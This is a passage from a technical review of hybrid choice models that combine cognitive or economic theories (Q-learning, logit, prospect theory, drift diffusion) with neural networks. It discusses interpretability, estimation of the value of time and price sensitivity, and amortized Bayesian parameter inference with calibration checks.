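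A small network may also miss part of the behavior. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) compares models on the Horizon Task, in which people choose between two options with either one or several choices left. A tiny recurrent network reduced prediction error by 31% relative to random guessing, compared with 22% for the standard cognitive model and up to 38.5% for larger networks. The paper also notes that a simple model may treat any regular pattern it can't represent as choice noise. A program that treats noise as carelessness would then mistake a consistent habit for repeated errors.

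Networks for individuals also need a lot of data. Ji-An and colleagues needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per animal before their networks beat the classical models, while people in these experiments usually complete 150 to 200. They therefore trained a large network on everyone, then trained a tiny one for each individual to match the large network's predictions. For one mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. However, because the large network learned from everyone, a feature of one person's small network may partly come from other people's data. Dezfouli, Ashtiani and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled behavioural representations*, had earlier tried to capture individual differences by giving each person a position in a low-dimensional space.

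### Charging the network for information

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, let the network decide how many variables it needs, but make it pay for each one. Their disentangled recurrent network has five stored numbers, and a separate small network updates each of them. Before the network can use a stored number z, the number passes through a noisy channel, which outputs a random draw from a normal distribution with mean mz and spread σ. Training sets m and σ for each channel and minimizes

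error in predicting choices + β × information passed through the channels

The penalty on a channel is zero when m = 0 and σ = 1, because its output is then pure noise and carries no information. Training therefore keeps a channel open only if the gain in prediction outweighs the penalty, weighted by β. Similar channels control which inputs each update can use.

Miller and colleagues tested this on simulated players with known rules. When the players used Q-learning on two options, the network left two of its five channels open, and the two stored numbers closely followed the players' Q-values. When the players used a different rule, which tracks the average reward and a preference separately, the network again kept two numbers and recovered which one depended on the other. On choices by 20 rats, networks with a low penalty on information predicted slightly better than the best hand-built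 model for that data.

However, the variables the network learns depend on the penalty weight β. For one rat, the network with β = 0.03 kept a single variable, which mixed seeking rewards with repeating earlier choices. At β = 0.01, it added a separate, slower variable for repetition. At β = 0.003, it added a third, very slow variable that changed how the other two were updated. Whether the model represents this rat's habit as a separate variable therefore depends on the researcher's choice of β. Prediction scores can guide that choice, but Miller and colleagues warn that even a well-fitting model is only a hypothesis about the animal's mechanism. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* (2025) extends the method to people in a more complex task with hidden structure.

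### Using simple models to explain a network

Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, used two simpler models to interpret an opaque neural network. Their data came from 965 people in a four-option bandit task. Given a person's last four choices and rewards, the main network predicted the next choice correctly 72.3% of the time. Q-learning reached 68.2%, and a network given the choices but not the rewards reached 69.9%.

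Fintz and colleagues then gave all three models invented sequences of choices and rewards. In one, options 1, 2, 3 and 4 were chosen in order and paid 20, 30, 70 and 80 points. The main network gave option 4 a probability of 82% for the next choice, and Q-learning gave it 48%. The reward-blind network, which predicted that the cycle would restart at option 1, gave it 4%. In another sequence, the choices alternated between options 1 and 2 and always paid 40 points. The main network gave option 1 a probability of 74%, compared with 50% from the reward-blind network and 20% from Q-learning. They infer that people follow rewards when one option is clearly best, and otherwise tend to continue a pattern.

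The invented sequences are informative because the simple models make different predictions for them. The reward-blind network's score on real choices is much weaker evidence, since a person's past choices carry a lot of information about her past rewards. For example, someone who has chosen option 3 six times in a row has probably been winning with it.

Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, measured how misleading this can be, using simulated players whose rule he knew. In one condition, the players chose according to learned rewards, apart from a small share of random choices. Xie replaced each player's past rewards with another player's and left the past choices unchanged. The typical probability that the true rule gave to the actual choices fell from 70% to 9%. For a language model fine-tuned on the players' choices, it fell only from 68% to 56%.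 Anyone who studied only the language model would wrongly conclude that rewards mattered little to the players. In some conditions, a plain Q-learning model predicted choices less well than the networks but responded more like the true rule when the rewards changed.

Xie tested how models respond to changed inputs and did not examine their internal parts, so his results don't contradict the sigmoid that Eckstein and colleagues found. His results do support testing a method for inspecting models on simulated people first. Eckstein and colleagues did this and found the same memory structure when they fitted their model to simulated choices. An especially useful test would simulate people who all follow plain Q-learning but have different learning rates. If the fitted memory model still showed a changing sensitivity to rewards, that sensitivity would be a product of the method.

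## Data from markets and travel: economic choice models with neural parts

A laboratory gamble consists of a few numbers that the experimenter sets. A commuter choosing between a bus and a car considers fares, travel times, the walk to the stop and the weather, but a researcher sees only some of these. Economists usually model such choices with the multinomial logit, a structural choice model that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. Most hybrids for market data add a neural network to this model.

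### The logit model and the value of time

The logit model divides the utility of each option i into a part that the researcher can compute and a part that she can't observe:

U_i = V_i + ε_i, with V_i = Σ β_d x_di

The x_di are attributes such as the fare and the minutes in the vehicle, and the coefficients β_d measure how much each one matters. If the unobserved parts ε_i are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail), the probability of choosing option i is

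P_i = e^(V_i) / Σ e^(V_j)

This is the choice rule of the reward-learning models without a separate noise parameter η, because the coefficients absorb it.

Suppose a commuter's coefficients are −0.4 per dollar and −0.05 per minute. A $2 bus ride of 40 minutes has a utility of −2.8, and a $6 car trip of 20 minutes has a utility of −3.4, so she takes the bus about 65% of the time. Her price elasticity is the percentage change in her bus use when the fare rises by 1%, here about −0.28. Her value of travel time is her time coefficient divided by her price coefficient, 0.05/0.4, or 12.5 cents a minute ($7.50 an hour). According to *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* (Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi, 2018), this ratio matters for many public transport policies, such as whether a faster line is worth its cost.

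The ratio also isn't affected by how carelessly the commuter chooses. If she chose twice as carelessly, both coefficients would be half as large, but her value of time would still be $7.50 an hour. Mistaken beliefs can still distort this estimate, because a commuter who always underestimates how long the bus takes makes the same choices as one who doesn't mind sitting on buses.

The formula assumes that every extra minute is equally unpleasant, and it predicts that riders who leave one option will switch to the others in proportion to those options' existing shares. If the true utility has a different form, the coefficients can be biased. A network could learn the correct form, but economists want to keep β_time and β_cost, so they have to choose where in the model to put the network.

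### A theory, a residual and a mixing weight

Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020), in *Theory-based residual neural networks*, add a neural residual N to the theory's utility and weight the two parts with a constant δ between 0 and 1:

V_i = (1 − δ) V_theory,i + δ N_i

*ResLogit* (2019) also corrects the logit's utility with a residual network. Wang and colleagues tried their design with the logit, prospect theory and hyperbolic discounting. In their version of prospect theory, the weight of a probability p is e^(−(−ln p)^α). The parameter α, the loss aversion λ and the exponent of the value function vary linearly with a person's age, schooling, income and other characteristics. In hyperbolic discounting, a payment x after t days is worth xβe^(−rt), where r is an ordinary discount rate and β further reduces the value of any delayed payment.

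For the logit, they used 8,418 choices from a 2017 survey in Singapore, in which people said whether they would walk, drive, or take a bus, a shared ride or an autonomous vehicle. For the other two theories, they used interviews that other researchers had conducted in Vietnam, with 5,249 choices between risky payments and 5,340 between earlier and later ones. They fitted the theory first, froze its parameters, and then trained the network on what it left unexplained, because they worried that a network trained at the same time would capture what the theory could have explained.

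They chose δ by trying 26 values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 and comparing the results on the test data. The table shows the hybrid with the δ they judged best. The last column uses the same measure as the comparison of reward-learning models, calculated here from the published losses.

| Choices | Model | Predicted correctly | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Logit | 50.6% | 29% |
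| | Hybrid, δ = 0.008 | 57.0% | 29% |
| | Network alone | 55.8% | 6% |
| Risk | Prospect theory | 69.2% | 55% |
| | Hybrid, δ = 0.9 | 89.2% | 71% |
| | Network alone | 88.3% | 70% |
| Delay | Hyperbolic discounting | 56.7% | 50% |
| | Hybrid, δ = 0.05 | 77.6% | 65% |
| | Network alone | 71.2% | 40% |

The hybrids predict better than the theories in all three cases, but they clearly beat the network only for delayed payments. For travel and risk, their lead over the network is about one percentage point on fewer than 1,700 test choices, which is within sampling error and slightly inflated because δ was picked on the test data. Wang and colleagues recommend a separate validation set for real applications. In the travel data, the theory helps mainly by reducing the network's overconfidence. The network alone often predicts the right option, but its wrong predictions are so confident that the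 typical probability it gives to the option actually chosen is 6%, lower than the 20% from guessing among five options.

### What the mixing weight measures

Wang and colleagues interpret the best δ as measuring how complete a theory is. By that measure, the logit (0.008) and hyperbolic discounting (0.05) capture most of the behavior, and prospect theory (0.9) captures little of it. They point out that the accuracy gap between theory and network follows the same order, at 5 points for the logit, 15 for hyperbolic discounting and 19 for prospect theory.

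However, δ is not the network's share of the utility, because the network can scale up its outputs to offset δ. With δ = 0.008, multiplying them by 125 cancels the weighting. In the risk data, δ = 0.00001 already raises accuracy from 69.2% to 75.6%, which would be impossible if the network supplied only one part in 100,000 of the utility. Wang and colleagues justify the weighting with a bound on overfitting, in which δ multiplies a measure of the network's capacity to fit random data, but that measure grows with the size of the network's weights. In practice, δ probably works by slowing the network's learning over a fixed number of training steps. If so, its effect depends on when training stops, as does that of the learning rate in Bourgin and colleagues' fine-tuning.

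Some of the 19-point gap may also come from differences between people that prospect theory could not capture, and its value and weighting functions may be sound. Each person in Vietnam answered a series of questions, and the network received her age, income and distance from the nearest market. If some of her answers were in the training data and others in the test data, the network could identify her by these characteristics and predict the rest from the answers it was trained on. Prospect theory's parameters could vary only linearly with the same characteristics.

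### Are the recovered quantities plausible?

For the travel data, Wang and colleagues computed elasticities from each model. The table gives the percentage change in a mode's share when its own cost rises by 1%.

| Mode | Logit | Hybrid | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | −0.58 | −0.94 | −1.84 |
| Ridesharing | −0.19 | −1.00 | −2.55 |
| Driving | −0.76 | −0.91 | −2.13 |
| Autonomous vehicle | −0.41 | −1.67 | −5.92 |

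All of them have the right sign, and the hybrid's values lie between the other two. But some of the hybrid's effects on other modes have the wrong sign. If the bus becomes more expensive, other modes should gain travelers. In the logit, each gains 0.15% for a 1% rise in the fare, but in the hybrid, walking loses 0.26%. Of the 36 effects of one mode's cost or travel time on another mode's share, 7 have the wrong sign in the hybrid, compared with 9 in the network alone and none in the logit. So the theory term makes the network's elasticities smaller but removes few of its wrong signs.

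The residual doesn't improve the theory's own parameters either, because Wang and colleagues freeze them before training the network. If the logit coefficients were biased because the utility had the wrong form, they remain biased, and the network learns to compensate for the bias. Training both parts together would allow the coefficients to change, but the network could then absorb the effects they are meant to capture. If the price coefficient changes from β to β′, adding (β − β′) × price × (1 − δ)/δ to the network's output N leaves every prediction the same. This holds for any residual that can include a linear term in price.

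### Keeping some variables out of the network

Sifringer and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the variables into two sets:

V_i = f(X; β) + r(Q; w)

The readable term f is usually linear and contains the variables X that the economist wants to interpret, such as time and cost. The network r, with weights w, receives only the remaining variables Q, such as age, income and trip purpose. Because X and Q don't overlap, changing the travel time changes only f, and if f is linear, each added unit of time changes utility by exactly β_time. This model is called a learning logit, and its two parts are estimated together.

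They tested the design on simulated choices between two options with the utility

V = −p + 0.5a + 0.5b + qc

Here p can stand for a price. The product qc represents an interaction that the economist doesn't know about. Sifringer and colleagues generated 1,000 choices for training and 200 for testing, and repeated this 100 times.

| Model | Typical probability of the actual choice | Average error in β_p | Average error in β_p/β_a |
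|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the true formula | 62.5% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| Logit without the interaction | 54.1% | 26.7% | 15.5% |
| Logit plus a network, same variables in both | 58.3% | 60% | 460% |
| Learning logit, with only q and c in the network | 61.6% | 7.1% | 11.3% |

The learning logit recovers the coefficients almost as well as a logit that has the correct formula. The model with the same variables in both parts predicts better than the ordinary logit, but its ratio of coefficients, which corresponds to a value of time, is wrong by a factor of several, so choosing between these models by prediction alone would give the less reliable estimate.

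The ordinary logit's coefficients are biased, but the ratio between them is fairly accurate. The missing interaction becomes part of the unobserved utility, where it acts like extra noise and shrinks all the coefficients by about the same factor. Some of the apparent randomness in a person's choices is therefore a regular response to something the modeler left out.

Another simulation, with true coefficients of −2 and 1, compared training orders. Training the logit and the network together gave estimates of −1.95 and 1.0. Fitting the logit first and the network afterward, as Wang and colleagues prefer, gave the same coefficients as a logit without a network. Joint training is better when the two parts have separate inputs but is a poor choice when they share inputs.

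Even when the theory and the network use different variables, strong correlation between those variables can make the estimates less accurate. When Sifringer and colleagues made a variable in the network correlate with p, the estimates stayed about as good as the true model's up to a correlation of 0.4, and better than the ordinary logit's up to 0.8. With fewer than 10 units, the network missed part of the interaction, and with many more than 100, it overfitted and the coefficients became less accurate.

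### The value of time in a real survey

Sifringer and colleagues then used a 1998 Swiss survey about Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic levitation train. They left out 9 answers with no recorded choice and 1,683 in which car, train and Swissmetro were not all available. They trained on 7,234 of the remaining 9,036 choices. The values of time below come from their coefficients. Their table labels the inverse ratio, the cost coefficient divided by the time coefficient, as value of time (0.52 for the ordinary logit and 0.94 for the last model).

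| Model | Typical probability of the actual choice | Value of time, francs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logit | 45% | 116 |
| Logit with all variables, 41 inputs | 48% | 75 |
| Logit plus a network, same variables in both | 50% | 77 |
| Learning logit, all the logit's variables in the readable term | 52% | 68 |
| Learning logit, only time, cost and frequency in the readable term | 54% | 64 |

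Adding the network cuts the estimated value of time almost in half. A train that saves ten minutes is worth 19 francs to a traveler according to the ordinary logit and 11 francs according to the last model, a difference that could reverse a planner's decision about whether to build a tunnel. The true value is unknown, but some evidence supports the lower estimate. It is stable for networks of 10 to 200 units. Two conventional extensions of the logit, which contain no network, also give lower values than the ordinary logit, about 17 and 14 francs for the same ten minutes, and the one that fits better gives the lower value.

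The main coefficients have plausible signs in every version, since people dislike longer trips, higher costs and longer gaps between departures. Other coefficients are less stable. Travelers with more luggage are less likely to drive in the ordinary logit (−0.11) but more likely to in the learning logit (+0.12), which seems more natural. The coefficient for holding an annual rail pass falls from 1.54 to 0.21 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Sifringer and colleagues checked the correlations between the two sets of variables and found nothing that would explain the drop. They suggest that the ordinary logit's poor fit produced the earlier estimate. But the network also received the type of ticket and who paid for it, and together these might identify pass holders, even if each correlates only weakly with having a pass.

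The better fit also reduces the apparent noise. A nested logit allows the unobserved parts of two options' appeal to be correlated. Fitted to the Swiss data, it gives a factor of 1.43 for car and train, where 1 means no correlation. Adding the network lowers the factor to 1, because the apparent correlation came from regular differences between travelers that the ordinary logit had left out.

A network can find less in a small sample. In another Swiss survey with 1,376 usable answers, a well-specified logit correctly predicted 76.7% of the 287 test choices. The learning logit predicted 79.2%, about seven more choices, and a network alone predicted 81.3%. The network alone did best on average, but its results varied much more from one training run to the next.

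### Networks that output each person's coefficients

The learning logit has one price coefficient for everybody. It can express that older people like trains more, but not that students mind fares more than executives do, because that would need a product of price and a personal characteristic, and price may not enter the network. *A Neural-embedded Choice Model* (2020) introduces TasteNet, which removes this limit by changing what the network computes. The network receives a person's characteristics z and returns her coefficients, which then enter an ordinary logit:

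V_i = Σ β_d(z) x_di

Price still affects utility only through a coefficient, so researchers can compute a value of time for each kind of traveler. On synthetic data, TasteNet learned the true nonlinear relation between characteristics and tastes, and on real choices it estimated a wider range of tastes than the standard logits it was compared with. Because its coefficients depend only on observed characteristics, two people of the same age, income and trip purpose get the same ones, and the model treats any remaining difference between them as noise.

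Farrell, Liang and Misra (2020), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, generalize the idea to almost any economic model with smooth equations. Their starting point is a loss ℓ(y, t, θ), which measures how badly the parameters θ explain a person's choice y under the conditions t. They replace θ with a function of her characteristics x, and a network learns that function by minimizing

(1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, tᵢ, θ(xᵢ))

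The network's last hidden layer feeds into a layer whose units are the parameters of the economic model, which uses them to predict a choice. Although no one observes the parameters, the network can learn them because similar people faced different prices, and the differences in their choices show how sensitive that type of person is to price. The method would fail if everyone with the same characteristics had faced the same price.

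### A loan experiment

The application uses a field experiment that Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues published in 2010. A lender in South Africa mailed offers of short-term loans and randomized both the interest rate and the content of the advertisement. Farrell and colleagues use the 40,507 customers whom the lender classed as high risk, of whom 2,371 applied. The probability that a customer applies at rate r is

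P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁(x) + θ₂(x) r)))

The level θ₁ depends on 8 customer characteristics and 11 features of the advertisement. The price sensitivity θ₂ depends only on the customer characteristics, because Farrell and colleagues assume that the advertisement doesn't change how people respond to the rate. The network has two hidden layers of ten units each. Its loss is −log P for a customer who applied and −log(1 − P) for one who didn't.

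They also show why they keep the logit formula instead of predicting applications directly. The data cover 46 interest rates and tens of thousands of customers, and a smoothed random forest and a plain network both fit reasonable demand curves to the observed rates. But the lender wants the most profitable rate, and only the logit gives a sensible one. The forest's demand curve is flat beyond the highest observed rates, which implies that revenue grows without limit and the best interest rate is infinite. The plain network's curve closely matches the logit's on the observed rates but departs from it beyond them. The logit's advantage comes from its assumptions, which the data can't confirm at rates the lender never offered.

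### The orthogonal correction

An economist usually wants an average over people, such as the average effect of the interest rate, with a confidence interval around it. The obvious method is to compute the quantity H for each person from the network's estimates and take the mean. This ignores that the network smooths over differences and makes errors, which the mean inherits. Farrell and colleagues add a correction for each person:

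ψᵢ = H(θ̂(xᵢ)) − H_θ Λ(xᵢ)⁻¹ ℓ_θ(yᵢ, tᵢ, θ̂(xᵢ))

Here ℓ_θ is the slope of the person's loss, H_θ is how much the quantity changes with the parameters, and Λ(x) measures how precisely the data for people like her determine the parameters. The estimate is the mean of the ψᵢ.

In the simplest case, θ₁ is the only parameter and the goal is to estimate its average. The correction for one customer is (y − P)/(P(1 − P)), where y is 1 if she applied and 0 if not, and P is the network's predicted probability that she would. Suppose the network predicts that 5% of a group will apply, but 6% do. On average the correction adds 0.01/0.0475, or about 0.21, to θ₁. The exact change needed is 0.19, so one step removes nearly all of the network's error.

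The error left after the correction depends on products of errors, such as the error in θ̂ times the error in the estimate of Λ. If each is smaller than about n^(−1/4), their product is smaller than n^(−1/2), the size of ordinary sampling error. For 40,507 customers, these thresholds are about 0.07 and 0.005, so the network can be fairly inaccurate without making the interval unreliable. Statisticians call a score with this property orthogonal.

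The method also needs cross-fitting. Farrell and colleagues divided the customers into 20 groups and estimated each group's parameters with a network trained on the other groups. If a customer's own answer were in the training data, the network could memorize it, which would make her gap y − P too small and the correction too weak.

The required accuracy is hard to reach with many continuous characteristics. In Farrell and colleagues' theorem, the network's squared error shrinks roughly like n^(−2p/(2p + d)), where d is the number of continuous characteristics and p is the number of times the parameter functions can be differentiated. Reaching the required accuracy takes p greater than d/2. The loan data have only two continuous characteristics, so two derivatives are enough, but ten characteristics would require at least six.

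At the average interest rate of 8.4%, raising the rate by one percentage point lowers the share of customers who apply by an estimated 0.263 points (95% interval 0.173 to 0.354), from a base of 5.9%. A simple logit on the same customers gives a drop of 0.25, and the original study found 0.29 on a larger sample. The sign and size are therefore plausible, and the network changes this average little. The individual effects vary considerably, and Farrell and colleagues use them to compute the most profitable rate for each customer. These rates average 14.26% (13.26% to 15.26%), and the expected profit is 4.95 cents per dollar offered (4.61 to 5.30).

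The correction matters more for profits than for the average effect. The corrected profit estimate lies outside the confidence interval that the uncorrected method gives. But the intervals don't account for errors in the assumptions. The best rates are far above the average offer of 8.4%, so they depend on the logit curve at rates for which there is little or no evidence. Because the data include only 280 defaults, Farrell and colleagues also had to assume that default risk depends on the rate in the same way for everyone.

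### Limits of the economic designs

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Farrell and colleagues warn that the normal approximation behind the intervals can be poor in some applications. They also note that Λ can be hard to invert when people with the same characteristics faced nearly the same price, in which case researchers have to drop or adjust some observations. In simulations of a simpler problem, estimating the average effect of a yes-or-no treatment, their correction performed about as well as an existing automatic method.

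The paper also leaves testing the economic formula to future work, arguing that structure comes from theory and usually not from data. The gamble experiments give some reason to worry about leaving it untested. Peterson and colleagues used thousands of problems with randomized payoffs to show that a payoff's value depends on the other options, which a formula of this kind rules out. In market data, such an effect would distort the estimates of θ₁ and θ₂ without warning. A network that makes the parameters vary with x could even hide the problem by improving the fit.

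The parameters are easy to interpret as descriptions of demand, but they are harder to interpret as descriptions of what people want. Farrell and colleagues list expected consumer welfare among the quantities that their method can estimate, with the standard logit formula

W = −log(1 + e^(θ₁ + θ₂r)) / θ₂

Anything that raises θ₁ raises W, including a more persuasive advertisement. If a new letter increased applications from 5.9% to 6.5% at the same interest rate, the formula would give about 11% more welfare, although the loan would be the same. That would be correct only if the letter told customers about something useful, rather than just reaching them at a weak moment. The lender randomized the letters, so the data can show how much each one changes demand, but not which of these happened.

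The price sensitivity θ₂ is ambiguous in the same way. One type of customer may hardly react to the interest rate because they urgently need the money, and another type may hardly react because they find the rate confusing. Both get a θ₂ near zero, so the profit calculation assigns both a high rate.

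## Tests on simulated people: networks that infer a theory's parameters

Farrell and colleagues' network learned its parameters from the choices of 40,507 real customers. A psychologist who wants to know one person's parameters usually has only a few hundred of that person's choices, but simulated people can supply the missing data. They also help because many theories of choice are easy to simulate but have no usable formula for the probability of a given record of choices.

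That probability, written p(x | θ) for a record x and parameters θ, is the likelihood. Most fitting methods need it. Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the θ that makes it largest, and Bayesian methods multiply it by a prior to get the posterior, which says how plausible each θ is given the record:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ)

For plain Q-learning, the likelihood is a product of one choice probability per trial. It is much harder to compute if the learner's attention sometimes lapses and what she learns on a trial depends on whether she was attending. Researchers can't see the lapses, so they would have to add up the probabilities of every possible sequence of attentive and inattentive trials. For 100 trials there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, about 10³⁰. Simulating the learner requires drawing only one sequence at random. Numerical approximations exist for many models, but *Flexible and efficient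 simulation-based inference for models of decision-making* points out that they typically take too much computation to use with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard Bayesian method, which evaluates the likelihood at thousands of parameter values.

An older workaround, approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), simulates many records and keeps the parameters that produced records similar to the real one on a few summary statistics, such as the share of rewarded choices. The researcher has to choose good statistics and start again for each new person.

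### Training on simulated people

Amortized inference does nearly all of its computing in a training phase, before any real data arrive. For example, it can estimate a person's utility exponent and choice noise from her answers to a set of gambles.

1. Draw an exponent and a noise parameter at random from the prior.
2. Simulate the answers that a person with these parameters would give.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times, and train a network to look at the answers and return a probability distribution over the parameters that produced them.
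4. Freeze the network's weights and give it a real person's answers.

*Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models* used this method to estimate the parameters of three theories of delay from 27 choices between earlier and later payments. These networks output parameters and never train on human data, unlike the networks that Bourgin and colleagues pretrained on BEAST's choices.

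If q(θ | x) is the probability density that the network gives to parameters θ after seeing the record x, training minimizes the average of

−log q(θ | x)

over all simulated pairs of parameters and records. A small example shows why this recovers the posterior. Suppose simulated people have an exponent of either 0.9 or 1, and that 70% of those who give a particular set of answers have 0.9. If the network assigns probability q to 0.9 when it sees these answers, its average loss on them is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, and the minimum is at exactly 0.7. Since 70% is also the posterior probability of 0.9 given these answers, the network does best by reporting the posterior.

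The general argument is the same. The average loss equals

average of KL(p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x)) + constant

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only if they are identical. The constant depends on the theory and the prior, so training can't change it. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to a network that returns the true posterior for every record the simulator can produce. The likelihood never has to be computed, because the simulated pairs already occur in the right proportions.

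Radev, Mertens and colleagues (2020), in *BayesFlow*, built this into a general method with two networks that train together. A summary network compresses a record of any length into a fixed list of numbers. An inference network then learns a reversible transformation between the parameters and a standard normal variable z. With a single parameter, the simplest such transformation is z = (θ − m) / s, where the network computes m and s from the record, and the loss becomes

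(θ − m)² / 2s² + log s

The first term rewards an m close to the true parameter, and the second penalizes unnecessary uncertainty. The researcher gets a posterior for a real person by drawing values of z and running the transformation backward. The full version chains several of these steps and lets the shift and scale of some parameters depend on the others, so the posterior can be curved or have several peaks. Radev and colleagues prove that the method is exact if both networks converge perfectly, but concede that this is unrealistic. The simulations are finite, the summary network may lose information, and the inference network may be too simple for the true posterior. The software has since reached a second version, *BayesFlow 2* (2026).

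In *Likelihood approximation networks (LANs) for fast inference of simulation models* (2021), Fengler, Govindarajan and colleagues train a network to learn the likelihood instead. They were concerned that researchers choose theories because the likelihood is known, when other theories might be better. The network approximates the likelihood of a single trial, so a conventional method can add up the log likelihoods of a person's trials and sample from the posterior. This is slower for each person, but the network doesn't need retraining if the prior or the number of trials changes. *JANA* (2023) trains networks for the posterior and the likelihood together.

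### Recovering known parameters

In a parameter recovery test, the researcher simulates new people with known parameters and compares the network's estimates with those parameters. The drift diffusion model, which explains both choices and response times, is useful here because its likelihood is known and MCMC can serve as a benchmark. In this model, evidence for the two options accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches one of two boundaries. The drift rate is the average speed of accumulation. The distance between the boundaries reflects the person's caution, meaning how much evidence they require. The non-decision time covers seeing the stimulus and pressing the key.

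In *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024) simulated 500 people with 200 choices each. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of each method, including a simple formula called EZ diffusion.

| Parameter | Values in the simulation | Network | MCMC | EZ diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift rate | 0.2 to 2 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.136 |
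| Boundary separation | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| Non-decision time (seconds) | 0.3 on average | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.045 |

The comparison covers the 471 people for whom MCMC converged. The network is as accurate as MCMC but slightly less precise, with posteriors about 12% wider for boundary separation and 25% wider for non-decision time.

Radev and colleagues applied their method to a version of this model in which the accumulating evidence can jump suddenly. The likelihood of this Lévy-flight model has no formula. Training took 23.2 hours, after which the network needed 60 milliseconds per person. An ABC method took 5.5 hours for one person, so the network takes less time in total for five or more people. With the largest number of trials, the errors for the six parameters ranged from 0.008 to 0.048 on a normalized scale. The parameter that controls the jumps was the hardest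 to estimate and needed the most data.

The best evidence for learning models comes from *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation* (2024), in which Rmus, Pan and colleagues trained recurrent networks to give a single best estimate of each parameter. On four models with a known likelihood, the network's average squared error was 0.32, compared with 0.35 for the best conventional method and 0.67 for maximum likelihood. They also tested two models with intractable likelihoods, a learner with lapses of attention and a learner who must first work out which cue matters. The table shows the rank correlation between true and estimated parameters.

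| Model | Parameter | ABC | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses of attention | Choice noise | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| | Learning rate | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| | Duration of lapses | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Choosing a cue | Choice noise | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| | Learning rate | 0.85 | 0.90 |

ABC did this well only after an extensive search for good summary statistics. ABC is the most common method in the field but not the strongest available. Rmus and colleagues did not compare their network with newer methods that learn summary statistics.

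A better estimation method can't make up for data that contain too little information. In a model with four parameters, the correlation between the true and estimated values of one of the two learning rates was 0.52 with the network and 0.53 with the best conventional method. The two methods' estimates also correlated highly with each other, so they were making the same mistakes. Rmus and colleagues infer that a few hundred trials don't determine this parameter well.

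### Calibration

A network's parameter estimates can be accurate on average while its uncertainty estimates are wrong. If the network is calibrated, its 90% intervals contain the true parameter for about 90% of simulated people. Simulation-based calibration is a more thorough check. For each simulated person, it draws, for example, 99 values from the network's posterior and counts how many are below the true value. If the posterior is right, the true value is another draw from the same distribution, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Too many counts near both 0 and 99 indicate overconfidence, and too many on one side indicate bias.

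Radev and colleagues found no systematic deviations for the Lévy-flight model. Another of their tests, on a model of animal populations, shows why the check matters. BayesFlow and a rival network method estimated one parameter with the same normalized error, 0.077, but the coverage error of their intervals was 0.013 for BayesFlow and 0.119 for the rival. In the same test they added a dummy parameter with no influence on the data, so its correct posterior was its prior. Among the methods whose full posteriors they compared, only BayesFlow and that rival returned it. Researchers need this behavior because a narrow posterior would hide the fact that a parameter isn't identifiable.

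These checks average over all the simulated people the prior can generate, but a researcher cares about the people she tested. *Posterior SBC* (2025) therefore simulates new records only from parameters that are plausible given the observed data. This revealed that one amortized network was miscalibrated for one parameter, and the network's estimates of that parameter were biased near the observed data.

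### Risk attitude or noise?

Two parameters can trade off against each other. Suppose a person chooses many times between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $120, and takes the gamble 62% of the time. If her utility exponent is 1, the gamble is worth 60 and the sure amount 50. With a noise parameter η of 0.05, the logistic rule gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. If her exponent is 0.9, the gamble is worth 37.2 and the sure amount 33.8, and an η of 0.149 also gives 62%.

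Every exponent above about 0.79 predicts 62% when paired with some η, so the posterior is a long curved ridge. A single estimate can be badly misleading. An exponent of 0.8 fits with an η of about 3, and an exponent of 1 fits with an η of 0.05, but their average, an exponent of 0.9 with an η of 1.53, predicts that she will gamble 99% of the time. A network that minimizes squared error returns averages of this kind, whereas a full posterior would show the ridge.

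The two explanations call for different advice. With an exponent of 1, she doesn't mind risk and chooses rather carelessly. With 0.9, she dislikes risk a little and chooses more consistently, even after allowing for the different units of utility. If the prize were $105, she would be better off by her own standards taking the gamble under the first explanation and the sure $50 under the second.

Other gambles can separate them:

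| Choice | Exponent 1, η = 0.05 | Exponent 0.9, η = 0.149 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $50 or 50% chance of $120 | 62% gamble | 62% gamble |
| Sure $50 or 50% chance of $100 | 50% | 42% |
| Sure $50 or 50% chance of $200 | 92% | 98% |
| Sure $500 or 50% chance of $1,000 | 50% | 6% |

The second row is informative because noise can pull a choice rate toward 50% but not past it. In this theory, a rate below 50% for a gamble with the same expected value as the sure amount must come from the utility function. As the prize increases, the person with exponent 0.9 starts to prefer the gamble at $108 and the other person at $100, whatever their noise. η can be inferred from how sharply their choices change around that point.

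However, the difference between 50% and 42% is small and would take about 140 choices to reach two standard errors. The gamble in the last row distinguishes the two people with far fewer choices. The chance of five refusals in a row is 3% for the first person and 72% for the second. That comparison assumes that η stays the same at ten times the stakes, which may not be true of real people. Before recruiting anyone, a researcher can run a parameter recovery test on the planned gambles and change them if the test can't separate the exponent from the noise.

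### Parameters that change during the task

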